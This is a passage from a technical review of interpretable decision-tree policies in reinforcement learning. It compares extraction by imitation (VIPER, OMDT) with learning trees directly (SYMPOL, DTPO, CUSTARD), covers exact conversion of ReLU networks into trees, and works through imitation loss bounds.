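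On Frozen Lake, the problem does seem to be the imitation target itself. A move on the slippery floor may carry the agent sideways into a hole. On the 12 × 12 map, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the best tree that OMDT found scored 0.68. The teacher's route often passes through the right side of the map, so VIPER used several leaves to copy its actions there. But the small tree rarely gets that far. It had too few leaves remaining for the region it does reach, and fell into holes on the left. OMDT's tree used its leaves on a simpler route. Exact Q-values did not help VIPER here because they measure how much return a mistake loses assuming the teacher takes over afterwards.

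OMDT ran out of time on this map and on five other environments, so its trees there may not be the best of their size. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope, OMDT's tree scored 0.52 and VIPER's scored −0.10, which is worse than acting at random. OMDT scored higher than VIPER on two of three versions of a computer-network task and almost the same on the third. On tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, OMDT's tree scored 0.43, well below the 0.80 scored by the tree that VIPER found by imitation in about 20 seconds.

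For tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, the integer program had about 61,000 variables. Solving time can grow exponentially with the program's size, so exact optimisation is more useful for evaluating other methods on small tasks than for learning policies on large ones.

Another experiment in the same work set no limit on the size of the imitating tree. It used dtcontrol, a tool that builds a tree copying the optimal policy in every state. For the 3D navigation task, dtcontrol's tree needed 68 tests, whereas OMDT's tree earned the same return with seven. An exact copy has to reproduce every distinction the optimal policy makes between states, and many of those distinctions evidently have little or no effect on reward.

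### Rewriting a network as a tree

All of this assumes that the student is small. If size doesn't matter, a tree can exactly reproduce a neural network built from ReLU neurons, which are among the most common, without any imitation. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons have positive sums, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear formula in the original features. An oblique tree can test the neurons one by one and store the right formula in each leaf.

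Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

z₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6
z₃ = 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

The network's output is −2.0h₁ − 2.4h₂ + 1.2h₃ + 1.4, where each h is the corresponding z if positive and 0 otherwise. For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5, the three sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is on. The tree tests "z₁ > 0", "z₂ > 0" and "z₃ > 0" in turn, takes the branches no, no and yes, and arrives at a leaf with the formula

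1.2(1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4 = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84.

This formula and the network both give 3.5. With more than one hidden layer, the tree tests the first layer's neurons first. Once their on-off pattern is fixed, each neuron in the next layer is a linear test of the original features.

Orfanos and Lelis trace the connection to 2014 work by Guido Montúfar and colleagues, and prove the equivalence for fully connected networks of this kind. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it for every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one without loops. The paper cautions that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge.

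The difficulty is that a network with n hidden neurons becomes a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ leaves. That is at most eight leaves for three neurons, about 4.3 billion for 32, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a fairly ordinary policy network with two layers of 64. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the same fact in reverse, training M neurons to compactly represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

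Most of the tree's 4.3 billion leaves are unreachable, because no input produces the combination of on and off neurons they represent. With two input features and one hidden layer of 32 neurons, a straight line separates the inputs that switch each neuron on from those that leave it off. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so the tree needs at most 529 leaves. The saving shrinks as features are added. With six features, the same 32 neurons can divide the input space into up to 1,149,017 pieces.

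In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build only the tree branches that some input can reach. They prove that, for fixed numbers of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size grows only polynomially with layer width. The polynomial's degree increases with the number of inputs. In their experiments, the trees for cart-pole, which has four state features, grew faster than those for mountain car, which has two. Each conversion took less than a minute.

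A running agent reaches even fewer leaves. Orfanos and Lelis trained networks with 32 hidden neurons on eight control tasks and counted the on-off patterns that occurred over 100 runs. The counts ranged from about 200 on Swimmer to about 5,000 on a two-legged walker. A tree with only those leaves would act exactly like the network in every state visited during those runs, but not necessarily elsewhere. Even 200 leaves, each with its own linear formula, would be a lot to read.

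Orfanos and Lelis also used very small networks, so that the exact tree would be short. A network with six hidden neurons becomes a tree of depth 6, and one with a single neuron becomes a tree with one test. In these cases, extraction and direct learning do not differ, because reinforcement learning trains the network on reward and the tree is the same policy as the network. No student has to be fitted, so nothing is lost through imitation. The drawbacks are that someone must choose the size of the tree before training, and that each test usually involves every feature. Orfanos and Lelis did not check how well people can understand the results.

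### Slanted boundaries and axis-aligned rules

Exact translation needs oblique tests. If axis-aligned rules approximate a slanted boundary instead, the number of rules can grow very quickly with the number of features. Garrido-Merchán analysed rules whose thresholds divide each of d features into B intervals, which cuts the state space into Bᵈ cells. A policy built from these rules takes one action throughout each cell, so it makes mistakes in the cells that the teacher's slanted boundary passes through. The number of these cells is proportional to Bᵈ⁻¹, and if all states are equally common, the share of states with the wrong action cannot fall faster than 1/B.

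For example, suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the teacher brakes when their average is at least 0.5. An oblique tree can represent this rule with one test. On a grid with two features and B = 10, the boundary runs diagonally across the square and cuts 10 cells in half. Each cell covers 1% of the square, so the best policy on this grid is wrong in 5% of states. With six features, the boundary cuts 55,252 cells in half and many others unevenly. Doubling B to 20 roughly halves the error in both cases, but it doubles the number of boundary cells with two features and multiplies it by about 32 with six.

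Garrido-Merchán's proof counts cells, although the abstract states the result as a number of rules. The two numbers can differ because one rule can cover many cells, but they are close in the braking example. Suppose every rule has the form "brake if these features lie in these ranges", and the agent does not brake if no rule applies. A rule that covered two of the halved cells would also cover a cell whose average is lower than both, where the teacher does not brake. Each halved cell therefore needs its own rule, and six features require about 55,000 rules. This argument does not cover ordered lists in which earlier rules make exceptions to later ones, which might be shorter.

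The result does not give the number of rules needed when the boundary depends on only a few of the features. Suppose there are six features and the teacher brakes when x₁ is at least x₂. The boundary cuts 100,000 cells in half, but nine rules can follow it as closely as the grid allows, because they can ignore the other four features. The first rule is "brake if x₁ ≥ 0.1 and x₂ < 0.1", the next uses 0.2 in both places, and so on up to 0.9. The number of rules needed depends on how many features the slanted test combines. The result is therefore less discouraging than it first appears, since useful slanted tests often combine only two features, as in INTERPRETER's speed test for an Atari game.

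The limits on axis-aligned rules apply equally to extraction and direct learning, but extraction favors following the teacher's boundary closely even when a simpler one would earn almost as much. Orfanos and Lelis trained a network with a single hidden neuron on mountain car and translated it into a tree. The tree's one test combined position and velocity, giving a slanted boundary, and its leaves held linear formulas. Velocity had by far the largest effect, so they simplified the policy by hand to "push left if v ≤ 0; otherwise, push right". The average return fell only from 92.8 to 92.2.

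## How much return does imitation lose?

Simplifying the mountain-car tree by hand reduced its return by only 0.6 points, while the looping tree on the four-cell grid lost all its return because of a single wrong choice. The identity behind VIPER's weights explains both results and can be derived in a few steps.

### The performance-difference identity

Let V, Q and A be the teacher's value, Q-value and advantage functions. Now let the student act. It visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. For each step t, compute

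γᵗ[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

and add up the results over the run. Each value after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is the student's discounted reward minus V(s₀). Averaged over many runs, that is J(S) − J(T), because V(s₀) is what the teacher would have earned from the same start.

The same sum has a second reading. Given the state and the action, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) averages Q(sₜ, aₜ), so each bracket averages Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), which is the advantage. Therefore

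J(T) − J(S) = −E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

Garrido-Merchán credits this result to Kakade and Langford's work of 2002, and Bastani and colleagues prove the undiscounted version.

On the four-cell grid, the looping tree errs only in the top-right cell, where it goes left. The teacher's value there is 99 and the Q-value of going left is 97.03, so the advantage is −1.97. With γ = 0.99, the student makes 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 49.75 discounted visits to this cell. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 98.01, the teacher's entire return. The loss per mistake is small because the advantage assumes that the teacher takes over afterwards, but the student stays in control and repeats the mistake.

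The two policies can also swap roles. Then the states come from the teacher's runs and the advantages from the student's own value function:

J(T) − J(S) = E[A_S(s₀, a₀) + γA_S(s₁, a₁) + …],

where a₀, a₁ and so on are now the teacher's actions. The teacher passes through the top-right cell once, at the second step. The student's value there is 0, while moving down would be worth 99, so the loss is 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 again. The same loss is either about fifty mistakes at 2 points each or a single mistake at 99.

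Methods such as Dpic, which combine the teacher's advantages with the teacher's states, use neither version. On the grid, such a method would estimate the loss as 0.99 × 1.97, or about 1.95, instead of 98.01.

### What agreement guarantees

Fidelity counts disagreements without pricing them. To turn it into a guarantee, one has to assume that every disagreement is as expensive as possible. Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states in the teacher's runs, with later visits discounted. Garrido-Merchán proves that the loss is at most

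2Rε/(1 − γ)².

The proof starts from the version of the identity that sums over the teacher's states. States where the two policies agree contribute nothing, because the advantage of a policy's own action is zero. A state where they disagree contributes at most 2R/(1 − γ), the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), and a fraction ε of them are to states where the policies disagree.

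With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1% disagreement, the bound is 200. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so any two policies differ by at most 200 anyway, and the bound guarantees nothing at 99% agreement. For it to guarantee a loss of at most one point, the student would have to disagree in no more than one state in 20,000.

A better proof could not tighten the bound much, because the loss on the grid is already close to it. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, so a disagreement can lower the return by at most 100, which halves the bound. The looping tree disagrees with the teacher in 0.99% of the teacher's discounted visits, which gives a bound of 99, and it loses 98.01. Fidelity also depends on which policy's runs supply the states. The looping tree agrees with the teacher in 99% of the states the teacher visits, but in about half of those it visits itself.

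Garrido-Merchán's experiments contain milder cases of the same problem. On Lunar Lander, rule lists fitted only to the teacher's runs agreed with the network more often as the number of thresholds grew, but their returns stayed between −467 and −240. With DAgger's extra data, returns rose with the number of thresholds, from −201 for the coarsest lists to 155 for the finest, compared with 221 for the network. On a key-and-door task from the MiniGrid collection, low agreement reduced the return very little. A rule list that matched its teacher in 90.7% of states earned 0.950, compared with the teacher's 0.966. Decision trees with about 98.7% agreement earned 0.968 or slightly more.

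### A certificate that prices each disagreement

When a task has a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, the 2R/(1 − γ) in the worst-case bound can be replaced with the size of the actual advantage in each state. Garrido-Merchán computes the student's value function exactly and uses it to find the advantage of the teacher's action in each state where the student and teacher disagree. The difference in return cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of these advantages, weighted by the teacher's discounted visits to each state.

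The test used the small world with two rooms, a key and a door. These are typical results over 15 seeds:

| Student | Disagreement with teacher | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a well-trained network | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Extracted from an undertrained network | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| The undertrained network's student after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

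With well-trained networks, the certificate was a median of about 13,700 times smaller than the worst-case bound. It equalled the actual difference because the student's action was at least as good as the teacher's in every state where they disagreed. When some disagreements help and others hurt, their effects partly cancel in the actual difference but not in the certificate. This explains the factor of two in the second row.

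The factor of 13,700 is less impressive than it sounds because the students from well-trained networks outperformed the teachers in the comparison, which makes the 0.073 a gain. A one-sided certificate, which counts only the states where the teacher's action is better, would put the loss at zero.

The teacher in this comparison is a version of the network that always takes the most probable action, whereas the network as trained chooses partly at random. For the undertrained networks, the teacher earned a return of only about 0.24, compared with about 0.71 for the network as trained, so a student can easily beat the teacher and still do worse than the network as trained.

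Anyone who can compute the certificate can also compute both returns and find the loss directly, since this requires the same model and the same kind of linear equations. The certificate is useful in practice because it shows which states account for the loss, and thus where an edit would help. In a larger task, one could estimate the advantages from sampled runs, but the estimates would have sampling error.

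### A bound that includes the size of the tree

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, object that VIPER's guarantee depends on the number of training samples and does not apply to a tree with a fixed size limit. They treat a tree as a way of sorting states into groups, one for each leaf. All states in a leaf have to share an action, and sharing costs

(average over states of the best Q-value) − (highest average Q-value of any single action).

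In the earlier cart-pole example, one leaf held 40 states with the pole upright, where Q(left) = 100 and Q(right) = 99, and two states with the pole about to fall, where Q(left) = 5 and Q(right) = 95. If each state took its own best action, the average Q-value would be 99.76. The best single action for the whole leaf is "right", which averages 98.81, so sharing a leaf lowers the average Q-value by 0.95.

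Chen and colleagues bound this cost by how similar the states in a leaf are. They write each state's Q-values as a vector, here (100, 99) or (5, 95), and measure its cosine distance from the leaf's average vector. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. Let ε now be the average cosine distance, L the maximum number of leaves and Q_max the length of the longest vector. The loss in average reward per step is then

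O(√(ε/(log₂(L + 1) − 1)) × Q_max).

For the cart-pole leaf, ε is about 0.012 and Q_max is about 141. The proof first derives a bound of √ε × Q_max for a single round of growing the tree. If the hidden constant is 1, this bound is about 15, sixteen times the return actually lost. The formula is therefore more useful as a training target than as a guarantee, and RGMDT uses it that way, grouping states to keep ε small. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting trees clearly outperform trees from heuristic methods on tasks including the D4RL benchmark.

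The role of L is harder to accept. The proof sketch gets the logarithm by dividing ε by the number of rounds it takes to grow a balanced tree. A very lopsided tree with the same number of leaves takes more rounds, so the same division would give it a smaller bound for the same ε, though there is no obvious reason why it should lose less return.

For a team of agents, the bound also increases in proportion to the number of agents. In this case, RGMDT grows the agents' trees in turn and recomputes each agent's Q-values given the others' current trees, because changing one tree can change which actions are best for the other agents.

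### When the student cannot represent the teacher

Much of the theory of imitation assumes that the student's policy class contains the teacher's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It divides the lost return into optimisation error from imperfect search, finite-sample error from too few examples, and misspecification error, which would remain even with perfect search and unlimited examples.

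Misspecification error depends on the teacher as well as the policy class. A class can contain an optimal policy but no policy that matches a particular optimal teacher, as in the four-cell grid.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method called STILE, which compares whole patterns of behaviour. Let d be the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. STILE looks for the policy whose d is closest to the teacher's. If the class is finite and the environment's transition probabilities are known, the loss is at most

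3/(1 − γ) × (smallest total difference between d for a policy in the class and d for the teacher),

plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. On the grid with the left-going teacher, the total difference is 1.96 for the optimal tree and 1.98 for the looping tree, so the target favours the right tree, though narrowly. The bound itself is 300 × 1.96 = 588, while the optimal tree loses nothing. Nearly all of the measured difference comes from the goal cell, where the choice of action has no effect on reward.

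Two of the difficulties that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe also apply to small trees. A student may learn what to do in the teacher's states but be unable to reach them, like a robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get that far. Or it may copy the teacher's next move but be unable to make the moves that should come after it. VIPER's tree on the large Frozen Lake map had the first problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend practising not only in the teacher's states but also in states that good policies within the student's class would visit.

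*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a better imitation algorithm does not remove this difficulty. If the teacher's policy belongs to the student's class, a learner that can ask the teacher for advice avoids a dependence on the class's spanning capacity, a measure of how widely its policies can spread over the possible states. The learner cannot avoid this dependence in general when the teacher's policy lies outside the class, even if the teacher is optimal and the class contains a policy that earns just as much. The proof uses a task with more than one optimal policy, and having more than one is also what causes the difficulty on the four-cell grid.

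*Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification as the probability that the student deviates from the teacher at least once during a run, which is a strict standard for long tasks. With an independent 1% chance of disagreement at each step, the probability of at least one deviation in 100 steps is 63%. On the grid, every tree with one test is certain to deviate from the left-going teacher, so the optimal tree and the looping one get the same score.

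These guarantees are conservative partly because they cover learners that never observe the reward. A researcher extracting a policy from a network usually has the reward function and a simulator, and can measure the student's return directly.

### SYMPOL against extracted trees

Marton and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the returns from direct learning and extraction. They trained each method for a million steps with five random seeds and tested each trained policy in five runs. For extraction, they fitted trees of depth 5 and depth 8 to their best networks with a simplified VIPER that resembles DAgger and leaves out the Q-value weights. They repeated the comparison with full VIPER, which cannot handle the continuous actions of mountain car and Pendulum.

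| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Extracted, depth 5 | Extracted, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 457 | 480 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −75 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −200 | −169 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | – | – |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | – | – |

SYMPOL and the extracted trees were nearly equal on Acrobot and mountain car, but SYMPOL led by a wide margin on Pendulum. On three of the five grid-world tasks, they all scored between 0.939 and 0.963. On the other two, SYMPOL beat the depth-8 extracted tree, scoring 0.964 to 0.845 on a map with random starting positions and 0.953 to 0.799 on the larger lava map. Marton and colleagues suggest that randomness and more complex transitions make a policy harder to distil.

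Tree size does not explain SYMPOL's lead. On the control tasks, its trees averaged 50.5 nodes, compared with 60.3 for extracted trees of depth 5 and 291.6 for those of depth 8. SYMPOL's depth limit was 7, so extraction with a limit of 8 could have produced any tree that SYMPOL could. On Pendulum, extraction therefore missed trees that score at least 531 points more than the ones it found. The extracted trees scored 663 points less than the network, so restricting the policy to trees of depth 8 or less can account for at most 132 of those points. On Lunar Lander, by the same reasoning, imitation accounts for at least 93 of the 391 points lost, and the other 298 remain unexplained.

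The missing Q-value weights do not explain the gap either, at least on the tasks where full VIPER could run. Its returns were within 20 points of the simplified version's on all three control tasks with discrete actions. Full VIPER could not run on Pendulum, which has the largest gap in the table, so the effect of the weights there is untested.

The tuning did favour SYMPOL somewhat. Marton and colleagues ran 60 trials each to tune SYMPOL and the networks. They chose SYMPOL's settings by the return of the final tree, but chose the networks' settings by the return of the network, regardless of how well a small tree could copy it.

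That difference may matter, because equally good teachers can produce students with very different returns. On cart-pole, networks trained with PPO and networks trained with A2C both scored the maximum of 500. Trees of depth 8 extracted from the PPO networks averaged 476, while those from the A2C networks averaged 223. Marton and colleagues suspect that A2C's policies are less settled and so harder to distil, but say that confirming this would need further experiments. Extracting a student from each of several good networks and keeping the one with the highest return might recover part of the loss.

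The 25 test runs come from five trained policies, so they give only five independent samples of how training turns out. A gap of a few points on Acrobot or mountain car could easily reverse with new seeds, but the gap of 531 on Pendulum is unlikely to.

### What Cohen's d measures

Marton and colleagues summarise the loss of return from conversion with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. For each method, they compare the trained model's validation return with the test return of the policy they would deploy. Averaged over the five control tasks, d is 3.449 for extracted trees of depth 5, 2.527 for depth 8 and −0.019 for SYMPOL.

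SYMPOL trains and deploys the same tree, so its d should be close to zero however badly the tree performs. On Lunar Lander, d was only 0.370 even though SYMPOL's trees did far worse than the network. The d values therefore do not show how SYMPOL's return compares with that of extracted trees.

A larger d also does not necessarily mean a larger loss. On Lunar Lander, replacing the network with a tree lowered the return by 453 points at depth 5 (d = 4.776) and by 406 at depth 8 (d = 8.155). The deeper trees lost less but had a higher d, presumably because their returns varied less between runs.

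Some of the measured effect does not come from conversion. The unconverted network's return on Pendulum fell from −169 in validation to −191 in the test, and its d of 1.195 would count as large. Validation returns were also used to choose the settings, so they are likely to be somewhat optimistic. SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because a value of −1.035 on mountain car, where the test went better than validation, offsets positive values on three other tasks. Without mountain car the average would be 0.24, still far below the figures for extraction. The raw returns are a better measure of how much return imitation loses.

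### The same tasks in other experiments

Other experiments show that extraction does not have to fail on Pendulum. Vos and Verwer used a version with two actions, full torque to the left or to the right, and VIPER's trees averaged −207 with at most 16 leaves. In PROPEL's experiments, VIPER's trees averaged −394. The extracted trees of depth 8 in Marton and colleagues' comparison had far more leaves but averaged −854.

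The type of action may explain part of this. When a tree predicts a continuous torque, a leaf that groups states needing full torque in opposite directions is likely to output a value close to zero, which is wrong for all of them. When there are only two actions, the leaf must output one of them, which is right for some of the states. The gap of 531 points comes from one extraction procedure on one version of the task, so it does not show how much return imitation loses in general.

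Results on Lunar Lander also differ between studies. Garrido-Merchán's finest rule lists had about 300 rules and earned an average return of 155. That is 305 points more than the extracted trees of depth 8 in Marton and colleagues' experiments, and 212 more than SYMPOL. Three hundred rules are hard to read, and the average comes from only five seeds, but extraction can evidently produce a symbolic policy that lands reasonably well if the policy is allowed to be large.

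### DTPO against VIPER

In Vos and Verwer's tests of 16-leaf trees on 17 tasks, VIPER and DTPO used nearly the same number of steps of experience. VIPER needed 10 million to train its teacher and about 4.7 million more to extract a tree.

VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. In only six tasks was the difference more than twice its standard error:

| Task | VIPER's tree | VIPER's teacher | DTPO's tree | PPO network |
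|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Navigation3D | 0 | 0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Maintaining a tree-shaped computer network | 4,843 | 4,840 | 5,412 | 5,506 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

DTPO won the last four, but imitation caused VIPER's loss in only one of them. As on Navigation3D, VIPER faithfully copied a poor teacher on the computer network and in the tiger game. Networks trained with PPO, the algorithm DTPO is based on, did much better on all three tasks. Vos and Verwer point out that DTPO tends to win where policy gradients suit the task, and VIPER where Q-learning does. Extracting trees from the PPO networks would have separated the effect of the teacher's quality from the return lost in copying it.

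Tic-tac-toe is the exception. The teacher scored 0.98 and VIPER's tree 0.67, a loss of 0.31. DTPO found trees within the same size limit that averaged 0.86, so imitation accounts for at least 0.19 of the loss and the size limit for at most 0.12.

VIPER's trees fell short of their teachers by more than two standard errors on only two of the 17 tasks, tic-tac-toe and Acrobot. With three seeds, this is a rough test that would miss moderate losses on tasks with noisy returns. On cart-pole, for example, VIPER's trees averaged 367 with a standard error of 121, while their teachers averaged 306. Even so, a good tree of 16 leaves lost little compared with its teacher on most of these tasks, and bad results came more often from a weak teacher than from the copying.

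In a two-page summary, Vos and Verwer describe DTPO's trees as significantly stronger than VIPER's at equal size on a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down. In the main comparison, however, VIPER had the higher average on this task, 444 to 414. A separate experiment varied the number of leaves and plotted the best of six seeds, which helps DTPO more because its results varied more between seeds. It also gave DTPO batches five times as large.

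### Evolved formulas

Hein and colleagues found that formulas evolved for return outperformed formulas evolved to imitate. Their comparison tests the effect of the objective more directly because they used genetic programming for both sets of formulas. Comparing SYMPOL with a standard tree-fitting algorithm changes the search method as well as the objective.

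## How hard is it to learn a decision tree from reward alone?

On Pendulum, DTPO learned much worse trees from reward than VIPER extracted by imitation. Kohler and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation for such failures. They studied a form of direct learning in which the agent builds the tree through its own actions, and argued that the agent must then learn without seeing the state.

### Paying to ask about the state

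*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach together with the CUSTARD method. An iterative bounding MDP wraps an ordinary task so that the policy sees a range for each feature instead of the state. Each range at first covers every value the feature can take. The agent can test whether feature j is at most v, which narrows that feature's range, leaves the state unchanged and earns a fixed reward ζ, originally a small penalty. It can also take an ordinary action, which earns the ordinary reward, changes the state and resets all the ranges.

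On the four-cell grid, x and y both run from 0 to 2. An agent that follows the optimal one-test tree from the top-left cell does the following:

| Step | Cell | Range of x | Range of y | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" (yes) | ζ |
| 2 | Top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Go right | 0 |
| 3 | Top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" (no) | ζ |
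| 4 | Top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Go down | 0 |
| 5 | Goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" (no) | ζ |
| 6 | Goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Go down | 1 |

After that, the agent repeats steps 5 and 6 forever.

A policy that sees only the ranges is a decision tree. To write the tree down, one looks up the policy's action for the full ranges. If that action is a question, it becomes the root test, and each answer gives a new set of ranges to look up. If it is an ordinary action, it becomes a leaf. The policy must not see the state itself, because it could then choose ordinary actions without asking any questions. It must not use memory or randomness, because a tree has the same test at a node every time.

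A neural network can represent the policy during training, and the tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly. CUSTARD therefore avoids the loss that comes from hardening a soft tree.

The reward ζ for each test determines the penalty for a larger tree. Suppose that in cart-pole ζ is −0.01 and a run lasts 200 steps without discounting. A tree that balances the pole with one test per step earns 200 − 2 = 198, and one that needs two tests per step earns 196. But ζ must stay below the highest ordinary reward. Otherwise, as *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, an agent does best by running tests forever. Learning algorithms can end up doing this even when ζ is low enough.

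### Learning without seeing the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the full state. In CUSTARD, the ranges are the observation. Kohler and colleagues point out that learning a tree this way means finding a deterministic memoryless policy for such a process, one that always responds to the same observation with the same action. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy of this kind. But when some of the state is hidden, the best policy usually needs to remember earlier observations, which a tree cannot do.

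Standard Q-learning struggles with this even on the grid. It estimates an action's value as the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value at the next observation. Suppose the agent has learned that x ≤ 1. Going right brings it closer to the goal and going left does not, but both earn 0 and reset the ranges. Both actions therefore lead to the same observation and get the same estimate.

Topin and colleagues recognised this problem and added a second Q-function that sees the complete state. It estimates future reward during training, and the finished policy doesn't need it. With it, the algorithm can learn that going right from the top-left cell leads to a better cell. Robotics researchers had developed a similar approach, asymmetric reinforcement learning, for tasks with hidden information.

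Even with this help, the value of an action under given ranges is an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by how often its policy leads there. Suppose the agent follows the one-test tree with ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. In the goal cell, following the tree is worth 74.87. Going down once without asking the question, then returning to the tree, is worth 75.13, because no question is useful there. The agent spends nearly all its time in the goal cell, so the average favours skipping the question. But the agent cannot tell when it is in the goal cell, so it would have to skip the question everywhere, which means it would always go down and never reach the goal from the left column. The update looks like an improvement for one observation, but it changes which states the agent visits and therefore the values of all its other actions.

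Chance can also beat any tree. These are the values of several policies at ζ = 0.5, averaged over the four possible starting cells:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Never ask; go right or down with equal probability | 98.3 |
| Ask "x ≤ 1?", then go right or down | 73.9 |
| Ask forever | 50.0 |
| Always go right | 49.8 |

The random policy reaches the goal within a few steps from any cell and never uses a step on a question. Kohler and colleagues exclude random policies because it is generally unclear how to interpret them, although this one is easy to read. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) notes that random memoryless policies are close to optimal in many tasks where deterministic ones may do poorly.

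Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, a result Kohler and colleagues take from Michael Littman's 1994 work. No known algorithm solves every problem of this type in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, even when all the transition probabilities are known. The grid, with six actions (four moves and two questions) and nine possible combinations of ranges, already has 6⁹, or about 10 million, deterministic memoryless policies. The problem is still NP-hard if random policies are allowed.

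This result covers partially observable tasks in general, and learning a tree is a special case that could be easier. Proving that it is equally hard would require showing that any partially observable task can be rewritten as a tree-learning problem. Kohler and colleagues show only that tree-learning problems can be rewritten as partially observable tasks, so their claim that tree learning is hard in practice rests on experiments.

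### Results on the four-cell grid

Kohler and colleagues tested Q-learning, its close relative Sarsa and a policy-gradient method, along with an asymmetric version of each. They trained each algorithm 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. The one-test tree is optimal among deterministic policies for nearly all of this range, but no algorithm found it at a high rate. The most common result was a single leaf, which repeats one move forever. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning returned one almost every time. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the standard versions. When ζ was 1 or more, the best policy was to ask forever, and the algorithms reliably learned it.

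Another experiment fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree in about 3% of runs. The same algorithm found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs when it could see the state, both on the original grid and on the version with questions. Most of the drop therefore comes from hiding the state rather than from adding the questions.

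These percentages pool all 192 combinations of settings, including bad ones, which is why Q-learning failed half the time on a fully visible grid of four cells. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the optimal tree in all ten runs, while the best policy-gradient setting succeeded in four out of ten. Luck is unlikely to explain the perfect results, even though each asymmetric method had 768 combinations to choose from. If every run had a 20% chance of success, a given combination would succeed in all ten runs about once in 10 million attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore learn this tree reliably, but only with careful tuning. On a new task, a user would not know the optimal tree and would have to judge each setting by its return.

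The reward scheme also made the experiment harder than it needed to be. Kohler and colleagues discount questions like moves, so asking before every move halves the number of steps that can collect reward. At ζ = 0, the one-test tree is worth 48.8 and a single leaf 49.8, even though the leaf never reaches the goal from half of the starting cells. The better tree scores higher only if the agent is rewarded for asking. Topin and colleagues avoid this by using a separate discount factor for questions, which can be 1. With that change and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the one-test tree would be worth 98.0 and the leaf still 49.8. The grid experiments did not test whether this wider margin makes learning easier.

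### Tasks where hidden state does no harm

If hidden information causes the failures, the algorithms should succeed on tasks where it doesn't matter. Kohler and colleagues tested this with classification. The agent sees only the ranges a data point falls in, asks questions, and earns a reward of 1 for naming the correct label. The next data point is drawn at random, whatever the agent answered. If the ranges include four data points and three are red, answering "red" earns 0.75 on average, regardless of what the policy does elsewhere. The ranges therefore work like the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. On a task with four data points, Q-learning, Sarsa and the policy-gradient method consistently found the optimal trees.

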